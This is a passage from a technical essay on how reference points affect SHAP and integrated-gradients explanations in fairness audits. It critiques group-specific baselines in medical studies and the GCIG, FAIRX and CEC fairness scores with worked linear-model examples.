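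conditional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, R_absent) over people whose R_S equals x_S

Here S is the set of present features, x_S holds the applicant's values for them, and R is a person from the sample.

The model that hires every man shows the difference. Its average score is 0.9. If sex comes first, knowing that the applicant is a man raises the expected score to 1, and lifting then adds nothing. If lifting comes first, knowing that he lifts well also raises the expected score to 1, because all good lifters in the data are men, and sex then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.05, so lifting gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

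Chen and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. A model that predicts mortality doesn't use body mass index, but conditional Shapley values make it look important because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. They say spreading importance this way may be desirable for detecting whether a model relies on a protected class through correlated features. Watson considers marginal and conditional values correct for different questions, and recommends marginal values for auditors who want to know what a model has learned.

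For comparing groups, conditional values have a particular drawback. Suppose the dataset records group membership, half the people belong to each group, and the score is simply income in thousands of dollars. The overall average is 52.5. Two applicants, one from each group, earn $60,000. In half the orders income comes first, and both applicants get 60 − 52.5 = 7.5 for it. In the other half group membership comes first, so the explainer compares each applicant's income with their own group's average, which gives 10 for A and 5 for B. The attributions are

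A: (7.5 + 10) / 2 = 8.75  B: (7.5 + 5) / 2 = 6.25

Half of the 5-point baseline term reappears, even though there is only one background sample and nobody chose group-specific reference points. Group membership gets −1.25 for A and +1.25 for B, although the model does not use it. Marginal Shapley values would give both applicants 7.5 for income and 0 for group membership.

Deleting the group column doesn't solve this if other columns contain the same information. A postcode that perfectly separated the groups would produce the same numbers. Several such proxies would make the problem worse, because income then gets a group-specific reference whenever at least one of them precedes it in the order. With k perfect proxies, that happens in k/(k + 1) of the orders. If the proxies carry no other information about income, the gap is 5k/(k + 1) points, or 4 points with four proxies. Imperfect proxies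 have a weaker effect, but a dataset may contain many of them.

An analyst may not see which people served as references. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people will match an applicant exactly on a height such as 5.879 feet, so software has to accept near matches or fit another model to estimate the averages. They class one version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, as an estimate of conditional values. This version takes its reference data from the trained trees, so the analyst supplies no background sample.

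### Splitting the data before running the explainer

A simpler way to get group-specific reference points is to divide the data by group and explain each part separately, using software that takes its references from the data it receives. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, the documentation for an Amazon cloud service, describes such a default. When the user supplies no reference point, the service computes one by clustering the input dataset. Clustering is a reasonable way to cover a large dataset with few references, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for small background samples. Applicants whose records are processed in one job all share the result, but if women's and men's records are processed in separate jobs, each group gets its own. The documentation also describes deliberately comparing an applicant with people from a similar demographic background, whereas here the user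 would do so by accident.

*Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, by Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), shows how much a feature's importance can differ between a whole test set and one ancestry group. The team trained a model to predict weekly doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose depends partly on variants of a gene called VKORC1. They averaged the absolute SHAP values for each feature, first over all 356 test patients and then separately by ancestry. One yes-or-no feature marks patients with two copies of the low-dose variant, a genotype called AA. Its importance was 8.1 mg per week overall but only 0.5 mg for Black patients, for whom age and weight ranked higher.

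The team drew each group's background sample from that group, which affected the published importances. With a shared background sample, the overall importance would equal the average of the groups' importances weighted by number of patients, which is 3.9. The reported overall importance is 8.1, higher than the figure for any group.

Allele frequencies explain most of the pattern. According to *Being precise with anticoagulation to reduce adverse drug reactions*, the low-dose variant makes up about 13% of gene copies in African-American populations, 92% in Asian populations and 40% in Caucasian populations. If a person's two copies are independent, about 1.7%, 85% and 16% of people in these groups have two copies of the variant, the AA genotype. In a linear model with group-specific means, the importance of a yes-or-no feature is 2wq(1 − q), where w is the feature's weight and q is the share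 of the group that has the feature. The table applies this formula to AA and to AG, the genotype with one copy of the variant, using the Caucasian frequency for patients of other or unspecified ancestry. The weights are the same for everyone, 18.6 mg for AA and 9 mg for AG, and were chosen to fit the reported results.

| Patients | AA, calculated | AA, reported | AG, calculated | AG, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
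| Black | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Asian | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Other or unspecified | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| All | 8.0 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Two weights reproduce all eight results to within about half a milligram. The low importance of AA for Black patients is therefore expected if the model gives the genotype the same effect in everyone, because few Black patients have it and so they hardly differ from one another on that feature. Under the same assumptions, using all patients as the background sample would raise the importance of AA for Black patients from 0.5 to about 5.9, well above the 3.8 that the team reports for age.

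Barmandah and colleagues instead take the drop as further evidence of a gap in their dataset, which lacks several gene variants that affect warfarin doses mainly in people of African ancestry. But the dataset does record VKORC1 for these patients, so the missing variants aren't needed to explain its low importance. The gap may still be harmful. The team cites a randomised trial in which African-American patients had worse control of their blood clotting when doctors used genetic information to set the dose, and that evidence doesn't depend on SHAP.

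They also repeated the analysis on a larger dataset with twelve ancestry labels. Age ranked first for seven labels, including three for Black patients, and a genetic feature ranked first for the other five. The background samples again came from each group, so the same cause could explain these differences. The team left out labels with fewer than ten patients, noting that a patient alone in a group is their own reference and gets zero for every feature. They treat this as a small-sample problem. More patients would make the estimates more stable, but each group would still have its own references.

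Other medical studies compare SHAP importances by sex without naming the background sample. *Machine Learning Analysis of Sex Differences in Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Risk Factors and Prognosis* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,418 patients with calcified coronary arteries. Among the metabolic and kidney conditions in its model, chronic kidney disease was the most important predictor of later heart problems in women, while diabetes was the most important in men. Kidney disease was also more common in women, at 9.4% against 5.4%. In a linear model with the same weight for both sexes, this difference alone would make the disease 1.7 times as important in women if each sex had its own mean as the reference point, and 1.3 times as important with a shared one. Kidney disease may still matter more for women, but the better evidence for this is a separate regression in the study, which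 found that the disease's association with heart problems was 1.68 times as strong in women (confidence interval 1.04 to 2.97).

Some researchers go further and train one model per group. Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, used data on 159 women and 378 men with a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. A measure of the artery's curvature had the largest SHAP values in the women's model, while peak stress on the artery wall had the largest in the men's. The two models have different formulas, and their reference points may differ too. Peak wall stress was lower on average in women but varied about as much as in men, so a difference in spread is unlikely to explain why it ranked higher in the men's model. The small sample is a more serious concern, since only 36 of the women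 had an aneurysm that ruptured or needed repair. The researchers could have separated the effect of the formulas from that of the reference points by calculating both models' SHAP values for the same patients from the same reference points.

For a single model, it is enough to run the explainer on everyone together and split the results by group afterwards. *Explainable machine learning for health disparities*, a study of type 2 diabetes, calculated SHAP values for the test participants and then averaged them within each racial or ethnic group. This approach gives every participant the same references if the Shapley values are marginal, but group-specific references can still enter through the features if the values are conditional.

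## A fairness score built on group-specific reference points

In the warfarin study, group-specific reference points were a by-product of splitting the patients by ancestry. Popoola and Sheppard used them deliberately in a fairness score they proposed in March 2026, called Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG). The score compares two explanations of the same person's prediction, one measured from each group's average. If the explanations differ, Popoola and Sheppard conclude that the model's reasoning depends on the group context. Their training method, FAIRX, adjusts a model to reduce the difference.

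Their reason is that a single global reference point may misrepresent what is normal in each group. Changing only the reference point looks like a controlled experiment, because the person stays the same and so can't cause a difference.

### Two explanations of one person

The calculation starts with the mean of each feature in four sets of people. For a lender, these sets are past borrowers split by group and by whether they repaid. An applicant's two reference points, b₀ and b₁, are the two groups' means for people with the same true outcome as the applicant. The split by true outcome follows equalized odds.

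The method then explains the applicant's score with integrated gradients, once from b₀ and once from b₁. Each explanation is a list of attributions, one per feature. To compare the proportions of the two lists and not their overall size, the method divides each list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared attributions. Apart from a constant factor, the applicant's score is the distance between the results:

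V(x) = ‖ IG(x; b₀) / ‖IG(x; b₀)‖ − IG(x; b₁) / ‖IG(x; b₁)‖ ‖

V is 0 when both explanations divide the credit among the features in the same proportions, and 2 when they are exactly opposite. GCIG is the average of V over many people, calculated separately for each true outcome and then combined.

FAIRX makes this average part of what the model minimises in training:

total loss = prediction error + λ₁ × GCIG + λ₂ × outcome unfairness

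The last term can be the equalized-odds gap, and the two λs set how much each kind of unfairness counts. Every update requires computing integrated gradients, usually with 8 or 16 steps, so training takes roughly 8 or 16 times as long.

### The applicant cancels out

For one feature of a linear model, the difference between the two attributions before normalization is

w(x − b₀) − w(x − b₁) = w(b₁ − b₀)

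The applicant's value x cancels, leaving only the baseline term. This is the earlier comparison of two applicants with the same person in both places, so the input term is zero. In a nonlinear model, the whole difference also comes from using two reference points, because both attributions belong to one person and would be equal from any shared reference point.

Popoola and Sheppard derive the linear result in their survey, giving the penalty as the sum of the squares of w(b₁ − b₀) over all features. They present this penalty as a strength of the method, but they call the same term spurious in their paper on credit decisions, from the same month.

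The survey's formula leaves out the normalization, so the score again depends on the individual applicant, in a way that is hard to interpret. Suppose a group-blind lender gives one point per thousand dollars of income and five points per year of credit history. Among borrowers who repaid, A's group averages $50,000 and B's group $55,000, and both average eight years of history. The table shows four applicants who would repay, with their attributions for income, then history.

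| Applicant | Attributions from A's average | Attributions from B's average | Difference | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000, 10 years | 20, 10 | 15, 10 | 5, 0 | 0.12 |
| $60,000, 10 years | 10, 10 | 5, 10 | 5, 0 | 0.32 |
| $52,000, 10 years | 2, 10 | −3, 10 | 5, 0 | 0.48 |
| $52,000, 8 years | 2, 0 | −3, 0 | 5, 0 | 2.00 |

The difference before normalization is the same for everyone, but V ranges from 0.12 to its maximum of 2. V tends to be highest for applicants close to the group averages, because their attributions are small and a fixed difference of 5 points changes the proportions more. The lender applies the same formula to all four applicants, so a high V doesn't mean that the lender treats an applicant unequally.

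V also depends on the choice of normalization. The March paper divides by the length used here in its definition, but by the sum of the absolute attributions in its training algorithm. Dividing by the sum would give the applicant with $60,000 a V of 0.24 instead of 0.32.

This lender is fair by the survey's own definition, which requires that people with the same relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations regardless of group. Two applicants with equal incomes and histories get the same V, and they get identical attributions whenever the reference point is the same. GCIG is still above zero because the lender uses income and the groups' average incomes differ.

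GCIG can also be zero for a lender that discriminates openly. The earlier lender, which has a different set of weights for each group, might choose the weights by looking up the applicant's group. If the two groups also have the same averages, b₀ and b₁ are the same point, so each applicant's two explanations are identical and V is 0 for everyone.

The score can detect unequal weighting if group membership is one of the inputs being explained, because the two reference points then differ on that input. Suppose both groups average $50,000, and the model gives A's group one point per thousand dollars of income and B's group two. For an applicant from A's group with $60,000, the attributions are 10 for income and 0 for group when measured from A's average, but 15 and −55 when measured from B's, which makes V about 1.2. Popoola and Sheppard define the model on the features alone and list the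 protected attribute separately, so in their set-up the score could detect unequal weighting only through features that stand in for the group, and that effect would be mixed with the effect of any difference in average income.

### What the penalty changes in a model

The averages come from the data, so training can lower GCIG only by changing how the model uses the features. If the lender in the table halves the weight on income, V for the applicant with $60,000 falls from 0.32 to 0.22. If it ignores income, V is 0 for everyone with a nonzero attribution for history. The penalty therefore pushes a model to rely less on features whose averages differ between the groups and more on features whose averages are similar.

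Because the explanations are normalized, the lender can also lower V for some applicants by giving income more weight. At ten points per thousand dollars, income dominates both explanations, and V for the same applicant falls to 0.10. But V rises from 0.48 to 1.85 for the applicant with an income of $52,000 and ten years of history, who earns more than A's average and less than B's. Whether the higher weight lowers the average V depends on how many applicants have incomes between the two means.

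In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard defend the pressure on such features by saying that they produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification". The idea is that a fair model should treat people with the same outcome alike, so any remaining difference in their features has no bearing on the outcome. Whether that is true depends on how the data arose.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish several ways groups can differ, two of which matter here. Under label shift, the groups have different rates of the outcome, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group. For example, a disease may be more common in one group but produce the same symptoms in both. The two reference points are then the same, and GCIG is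 zero for every model that uses only those features.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs between groups, but the features lead to the outcome in the same way. Income and repayment could easily follow this pattern. Suppose half of A's group earns $40,000 and half earns $60,000, while in B's group a quarter earns $40,000 and three quarters earn $60,000. In both groups, 50% of the lower earners repay and 90% of the higher earners do. The average incomes are $50,000 in A's group and $55,000 in B's. Among those who repay, the averages are about $52,900 and $56,900, so comparing only people with the same outcome reduces the gap only from $5,000 to about $4,000.

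Here income clearly helps predict repayment, and it does so in the same way for both groups. A lender that used it would still have a positive GCIG, and one that dropped it to avoid the penalty could no longer distinguish applicants with a 50% chance of repaying from those with a 90% chance. Pfohl and colleagues show a similar problem with equalized odds. Under covariate shift, even the most accurate possible predictor generally gives different scores to people from different groups who have the same outcome.

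### Results on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard tested FAIRX on four public datasets: German Credit, with 1,000 borrowers; COMPAS, with 6,172 defendants; Adult, which records who earns more than $50,000; and Bank Marketing, which records which of 45,211 customers opened a deposit. They compared it with an ordinary neural network and with five methods that aim for fair outcomes by adjusting the data before training, adding constraints or an adversary during training, or setting different decision thresholds for each group afterwards. The table compares FAIRX with the ordinary network. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates, and F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

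| Dataset | GCIG, ordinary network | GCIG, FAIRX | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary and FAIRX | F1, ordinary and FAIRX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.333 and 0.120 | 0.830 and 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.023 and 0.023 | 0.967 and 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.142 and 0.141 | 0.669 and 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.076 and 0.062 | 0.538 and 0.534 |

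FAIRX had the lowest GCIG of all seven methods on every dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy. This shows that the penalty works as an optimisation target and that the improvement carries over to people outside the training data. It doesn't show that the models weigh features more equally across groups. FAIRX is the only method that trains on GCIG, so it should score best on that measure, and the experiments include no independent measure of unequal weighting. A more telling test would build one model that uses a single formula for everyone and another that uses different weights for each group, then check whether their GCIG scores differ.

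The method that sets separate thresholds hints at how much GCIG varies for other reasons. It changes only each group's threshold on a trained network, which leaves the network's raw scores and their attributions unchanged. Its GCIG should therefore be close to the ordinary network's, but it was 30% higher on Adult (0.248 against 0.191) and 31% lower on Bank Marketing (0.116 against 0.169). The thresholds can't explain these differences, so the underlying networks or the calculation of the explanations must have differed.

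On COMPAS, five of the seven methods, including FAIRX, had the same F1 and the same equalized-odds gap to three decimal places, but their GCIG ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that models can reach equally fair outcomes through different decision processes. The five sets of models may well differ internally, but if they make nearly the same predictions, the most likely explanation is that several features carry the same information, and FAIRX shifts weight towards those on which the groups are more alike. This does change the model, but the group-blind lender could make the same change without having treated anybody unequally before.

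Popoola and Sheppard also correlated GCIG with the equalized-odds gap over 140 trained models (seven methods, four datasets and five rounds of cross-validation). The correlation was 0.244, so the equalized-odds gap explains about 6% of the variation in GCIG. It was 0.383 on German Credit and 0.263 on Bank Marketing, but slightly negative on the other two datasets. They conclude that outcome fairness and procedural fairness are partly distinct.

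The weak correlation suggests that GCIG and the equalized-odds gap measure different things, but it is not evidence that GCIG measures procedural fairness. The p-value of 0.0037 overstates the strength of the result because the 140 models share training data and 20 of them come from FAIRX, which trains on both quantities.

The ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, is harder to reconcile with the main results. On COMPAS again, GCIG was 0.030 with neither penalty, 0.034 with only the outcome penalty, 0.028 with only the GCIG penalty, and 0.023 with both. But in the main results the ordinary network scored 0.193 on COMPAS and FAIRX scored 0.034, so the ablation's model with no penalty already did better than the finished method. Popoola and Sheppard do not comment on the discrepancy.

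The paper interprets the rise from 0.030 to 0.034 as a sign that optimising outcomes alone makes procedural fairness 14% worse. The change is smaller than FAIRX's standard deviation of 0.006 between rounds on the same dataset, and the ablation reports no standard deviations of its own. The outcome penalty didn't change outcomes either, as the equalized-odds gap was 0.017 in all four versions.

### A use as an outcome penalty

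In a linear model, the terms inside GCIG, w(b₁ − b₀), add up over all features to the difference between the two groups' average scores among people with the same true outcome. In the four-applicant example, this sum is 5 + 0, so borrowers who repay score 5 points higher on average if they are in B's group. Shrinking each feature's term limits the difference, which tends to bring the groups' approval rates among good borrowers closer together. It also prevents large terms of opposite sign from cancelling in the total.

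Özbulak and colleagues test nearly this penalty in medical-imaging experiments. For two groups, their attribution gap is w(b₁ − b₀) times the other group's share of the people with that outcome. They use the network's internal features and do not normalize each person's attributions. Adding the penalty to three existing outcome penalties lowered the equalized-odds difference by 9.0% to 38.7% and changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

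Part of that gain may come from a wider search. Özbulak and colleagues tried 5 settings for each outcome penalty alone but 25 for each combination, then compared the best results on the test data. The best of 25 will usually beat the best of 5 even if the extra penalty does nothing. Still, the improvement appeared in all six comparisons, and the extra penalty is not directly defined in terms of equalized odds.

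The differences before normalization, like the chart in the SHAP tutorial, also show how much each feature contributes to a score gap. In a linear credit model, income might contribute 5 points to the gap between equally reliable borrowers, and postcode might contribute 3. GCIG treats the two features alike, although a lender may be able to justify using income but not postcode.

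## What a shared reference point repairs and what it leaves

In May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard replaced GCIG's group-specific reference points with a shared one. Their new method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), takes two similar people from different groups and measures both people's attributions from the same point. In a linear model, this removes the baseline term. But the remaining gap still depends on the reference point if the model weights features differently for the two groups, and their fairness score depends on the reference point even when the weights are equal.

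### How CEC compares two people

An auditor first lists the features that may legitimately decide the case. Popoola and Sheppard call these financial features and require each one to reflect the ability to repay, be legal to use under fair-lending law, and not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income, credit score and length of credit history usually qualify, but a home address does not. The auditor then matches applicants across the two groups on these features and on the true outcome.

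Requiring the same outcome is meant to ensure that the two people are equally creditworthy. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that this works imperfectly, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The matched person keeps their whole record, including the features that the matching ignored, so two applicants with nearly the same income may live in very different areas. GCIG, which Popoola and Sheppard proposed in March, had no input term because it explained one person twice, but CEC reintroduces that term.

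Germino, Zhao and colleagues, in *Explanation Difference*, avoid input differences in another way. They copy each person's record, change only the protected attribute, and add up the differences between the two explanations. Any difference must then come from the protected attribute. But if the model does not take that attribute as an input, both records get the same explanation and the score is zero, even if the model uses postcode as a substitute. CEC can react to postcode, but it also reacts to every other difference between the two people being compared.

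The reference point in CEC is the average of the first person's group, again among people with the same true outcome. Both people in a pair have the same reference point, but it may differ between pairs.

Popoola and Sheppard then sort the pairs into four regimes according to whether the two people get the same prediction and whether their explanations agree:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations differ |
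|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | A: fully fair | B: hidden bias |
| Different predictions | C: outcome unfair | D: severely unfair |

Regime B interests them most because a test of outcomes cannot detect it. But the regimes' names imply more than the two checks can establish. If a lender gives one point per thousand dollars of income and approves applicants with at least 61 points, it rejects someone who earns $60,000 and approves someone who earns $62,000. The pair falls into regime C, although the lender applied the same rule to both. Conversely, a lender might deduct 12 points from everyone in one group. If the deduction is not among the inputs being explained, it changes no attribution, so a pair in which both people are still approved would count as fully fair.

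### What the theorem proves

Popoola and Sheppard support the shared reference point with a theorem about the gap between two people's attributions for one feature. Let x and x′ be the two incomes, b the shared reference income, and s the slope of the model's output with respect to income at the first applicant's position. The theorem states that

gap ≈ s × (x − x′)

The proof assumes a roughly constant slope s along both applicants' integrated-gradients paths, so the attributions are s(x − b) and s(x′ − b). Subtracting one from the other cancels b.

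The proof assumes that the slope at the first applicant's position also applies to the second applicant. If the model gave the second applicant's group fewer points per dollar, the slope along that applicant's path would be different and the proof would not apply. Popoola and Sheppard call the theorem "Baseline Consistency Isolates Discrimination", but it shows that the gap equals weight × input difference only for models that weight both groups' inputs equally.

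An auditor can still use the theorem as a benchmark. If the weight is 1 and the incomes differ by 2, any gap other than 2 in size means that one of the assumptions has failed. Unequal weighting is only one possible cause. For example, the earlier score multiplies income by years in the job. Suppose two applicants both earn $60,000, but one has two years in the job and the other has four. With a reference point of $50,000 and one year, their attributions for income are 15 and 25. The theorem predicts no gap because the incomes are equal, but the actual gap is 10, even though the formula is the same for everyone.

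Popoola and Sheppard say that the approximation improves as the matches get closer. That is true in this example, because two applicants with the same years would get the same attribution. But the match has to be close on every feature the model uses, and CEC matches only on financial ones.

### The gap when weights are unequal

The missing case is easy to derive for a linear model. If the weight on income is w₀ for A's group and w₁ for B's, the gap from a shared reference point is

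w₀(x − b) − w₁(x′ − b) = w₀(x − x′) + (w₀ − w₁)(x′ − b)

The baseline term disappears because the groups' averages no longer appear separately. The input term is unchanged. The last term contains the unequal weighting, but it multiplies the difference in weights by the distance between B's income and the reference point. The auditor's choice of reference point therefore affects how much unequal weighting appears to exist.

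Suppose A and B both earn $60,000, and the lender gives A 1 point per thousand dollars of income and B 0.8 points. A scores 60 and B scores 48. The table shows how the 12-point difference divides between the base values and the attributions.

| Shared reference income | Base values, A and B | Gap in base values | Attributions, A and B | Gap in attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 60 and 48 | 12 |
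| 50 | 50 and 40 | 10 | 10 and 8 | 2 |
| 60 | 60 and 48 | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 and 56 | 14 | −10 and −8 | −2 |

With a reference of 50, income appears to help A more than B. With 60, there is no gap, because both applicants match the reference. With 70, both fall short, and the shortfall hurts B less because each dollar counts for less in B's group. An auditor who looked only at the attributions could report a bias against B, no bias or a bias against A for the same pair and lender, depending on the reference.

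The two gaps always add up to 12, so the auditor needs to report the base values too. With a group-blind model, a shared reference point gives everyone the same base value, so if the base values differ, the lender must be using different formulas for different groups.

Research on wage gaps has the same problem. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, shows that when a researcher moves a variable's zero point by an amount a, the part of the gap credited to group membership and the part credited to the variable change in opposite directions, each by a times the difference in slopes, so their total stays the same. Jann concludes that the detailed results are meaningful only for variables with a natural zero.

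Income has a natural zero, and the first row of the table uses it as the reference point, so all 12 points appear in the attributions. This works for a lender with a linear model, but in a nonlinear model the path from zero passes through incomes that hardly any applicant has, where the model may behave erratically. Age and credit scores have no useful zero.

Even comparing base values can fail to reveal unequal weighting at one particular reference point. Suppose the lender adds 12 points to every score in B's group, so that A and B both score 60. With a reference of 60, the base values are equal and both attributions are zero. Yet a $10,000 raise would still add 10 points to A's score and only 8 to B's.

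Using a second shared reference point solves this problem. In the table, the gap in attributions falls from 2 to −2 as the reference rises from 50 to 70 thousand dollars. That is a drop of 0.2 points per thousand dollars, which equals the difference between the two weights. The calculation also works when the applicants' incomes differ, because the input term does not depend on the reference. With equal weights, the gap would not change. In a nonlinear model, interactions unrelated to group can also make the gap change with the reference, so a change calls for further checks.

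### When group membership is an input

In the table, the lender has two separate formulas. More often, a lender uses a single model with group membership as one of its inputs, and the explanation method then has to assign attributions to both group and income.

Keep the weights of 1 and 0.8, and use the average member of A's group as the reference, with an income of 50. Applicant A gets 10 points for income and none for group. Applicant B differs from the reference on both inputs, so the Shapley rule averages over two orders:

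- If income changes first, the score rises from 50 to 60. Changing the group then lowers it from 60 to 48.
- If group changes first, the score falls from 50 to 40. Changing the income then raises it from 40 to 48.

Income adds 10 in one order and 8 in the other, so its attribution is 9, and the attribution for group is −11. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers. The gap between A and B in income's attribution is now 1 point, down from 2 in the table, although the lender's treatment of B has not changed.

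The other point has gone into the attribution for group. Compared with the reference, B's income alone adds 10 points and B's group alone subtracts 10. Together they produce −2 rather than 0. This −2 is the interaction, meaning that the ten thousand dollars above the reference add 2 fewer points in B's group. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features that take part in it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives this equal split for averages over a background sample with independent features.

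Weighting a feature differently by group is an interaction between group and that feature, so this division affects every comparison of the kind CEC makes. When group is an input, the reference point in CEC always has the first applicant's group.

The remedy is to use reference points that match on every feature except group. A and B are then each compared with someone in their own group who earns $50,000. A gets 10 points for income and B gets 8, which restores the gap of 2. Because the reference incomes are equal, a difference between the groups' average incomes cannot create a gap, as it can with group-specific reference points. The auditor also has to report the base values, 50 for A and 40 for B, because they account for the other 10 points of the difference in scores.

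The remedy is harder to apply when the model uses other features as proxies for group. If the lender gives income less weight in certain postcodes, the auditor would have to keep each applicant's own postcode in the reference point too. That requires knowing which features are proxies, and a postcode may also carry information unrelated to group.

### Normalizing brings the reference point back

Popoola and Sheppard do not use the gaps themselves as their score. As in GCIG, they first divide each person's list of attributions by its length. They then take the distance between the two results and halve it, so that the score runs from 0 (the same proportions) to 1 (exactly opposite). Writing u and v for the two lists,

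CEC score = ½ ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

A score of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two lists.

The theorem does not cover this score. The reference point cancels in the plain difference u − v for a linear model with equal weights. Dividing by the lengths of u and v prevents this cancellation, because each length depends on how far the person is from the reference point.

Take a model that adds two features with a weight of 1 each, and two people with the values (52, 50) and (50, 52). The plain difference between their attributions is (2, −2) from any shared reference point. The scores are very different:

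| Shared reference point | Attributions | CEC score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (52, 50) and (50, 52) | 0.02 |
| (50, 50) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.71 |
| (51, 51) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1.00 |

The model is group-blind and the two people are nearly identical, but the score can range from almost perfect agreement to the greatest possible disagreement, depending on the reference point.

Popoola and Sheppard recognise that a model which treats the groups identically can have a score above zero, but they say that match quality bounds this residual. The example contradicts them. If the two people were only a hundredth of a point away from (50, 50), at (50.01, 50) and (50, 50.01), the score from that reference would still be 0.71. The bound that does hold is

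CEC score ≤ ‖u − v‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖)

with equality when the two lists are equally long. In a linear model with equal weights, a closer match shrinks the top of this fraction. The bottom depends on how far the two people are from the reference, which in CEC is an average. As with GCIG, ordinary applicants therefore tend to get the highest scores.

Normalizing can also hide discrimination. If a lender gives one group 20% fewer points on every feature, the proportions stay the same. Two applicants who differ only in group would then have a score of 0 unless group itself is among the explained inputs. Popoola and Sheppard prove that unequal weights produce a positive score for almost all possible parameters, but a uniform discount is an exception, and a lender could easily create it by multiplying every score in a group by 0.8.

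The order of the pair matters too, because the reference comes from the first person's group. The group-blind lender gives one point per thousand dollars and five per year of credit history. Applicant A has $52,000 and ten years, and comes from a group that averages $50,000 and eight years. Applicant B has $54,000 and nine years, and comes from a group that averages $55,000 and eight years. If A comes first, the attributions for A and B are (2, 10) and (4, 5), and the score is 0.24. If B comes first, they are (−3, 10) and (−1, 5), and the score is 0.05. Using one average for everyone would remove this inconsistency, but the result would still depend on which average the auditor picked.

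### Results on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard trained neural networks to make accurate predictions while keeping both the equalized-odds gap and the squared CEC score small. They used German Credit, Adult, a synthetic dataset, and mortgage applications from 2024 that US lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). The table compares these networks with ordinary ones.

| Dataset | CEC score, ordinary and CEC-trained | Share in hidden-bias regime | F1 |
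|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 and 0.208 | 67.9% and 17.1% | 0.826 and 0.815 |
| Adult | 0.478 and 0.083 | 67.8% and 1.0% | 0.678 and 0.656 |
| HMDA | 0.360 and 0.159 | 50.7% and 1.0% | 0.989 and 0.968 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 and 0.275 | 38.9% and 30.0% | 0.937 and 0.951 |

The CEC-trained networks also scored lower than five methods that aim for fair outcomes. As with FAIRX, this shows only that the optimisation worked. The synthetic data provide the best evidence on whether the score measures unequal weighting.

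Popoola and Sheppard generated 10,000 records with ten financial features, five proxies for group and five noise features. Only the proxies differ between the groups. The financial features alone determine the true outcome, apart from some random error, and they are independent of group. Group and its proxies therefore don't help a model predict the outcome. The ordinary network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but it still scored 0.293, and the method classed 38.9% of people as victims of hidden bias.

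Popoola and Sheppard attribute this to procedural bias they embedded in the data. But nothing in their description makes the outcome depend on group, so imperfect matching is the more likely cause. A rough calculation supports this. The 8,000 training records give about 2,000 candidates for each combination of group and outcome. If the ten financial features are independent and normally distributed, the nearest candidate is typically about 1.6 standard deviations away, and a person is typically about 3 standard deviations from the average. For a linear model with equal weights on all ten features, the bound above then gives a score of about 1.6/(3 + 3) = 0.27. A perfectly group-blind model would therefore score almost as high as the ordinary network did. This would also explain why training on the score lowered it only to 0.275.

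The share of people in the hidden-bias regime is even harder to interpret, because Popoola and Sheppard don't state how different two explanations must be to count as different reasoning. On the synthetic data, about 9% of people moved out of the regime when the average score fell by only 0.018.

German Credit has the highest score for an ordinary network and only 1,000 records, which makes good matches scarce. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects their own test, which compares the SHAP explanations of 100 matched pairs and reports a p-value. A value near 1 means that the two groups' explanations are similar. They trained models that should pass the test by using only features with little correlation to the protected attribute. These models scored at least 0.94 on eight of nine datasets, but 0.525 on German Credit.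 When they drew matches from all 1,000 records instead of only the 200 in the test set, the average distance within pairs fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the p-value rose to 0.708. They recommend choosing matches from at least 1,000 records, or generating synthetic matches when the data are too sparse.

Popoola and Sheppard say the high score on German Credit comes from historical segregation in the labour market, which made features such as employment tenure correlate with gender. But employment tenure is not one of the seven features they match on. Two people in a pair can therefore have very different tenures, and a group-blind model that uses tenure will then give them different attributions for it.

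This also suggests how training can lower the score without making any weights more equal. Suppose a group-blind model uses two features and a pair matches on only one. The pair's attributions are (10, 5) and (10, −5), for a score of 0.45. If the model halves the weight on the unmatched feature, the attributions become (10, 2.5) and (10, −2.5), and the score falls to 0.24. The penalty pushes a model towards the features on which pairs match well. On Adult, these are probably the four that Popoola and Sheppard use for matching (capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation). Education and marital status, which they exclude as possible proxies, would then lose weight. An auditor may welcome that change, but it can happen in a model that never treated the groups differently.

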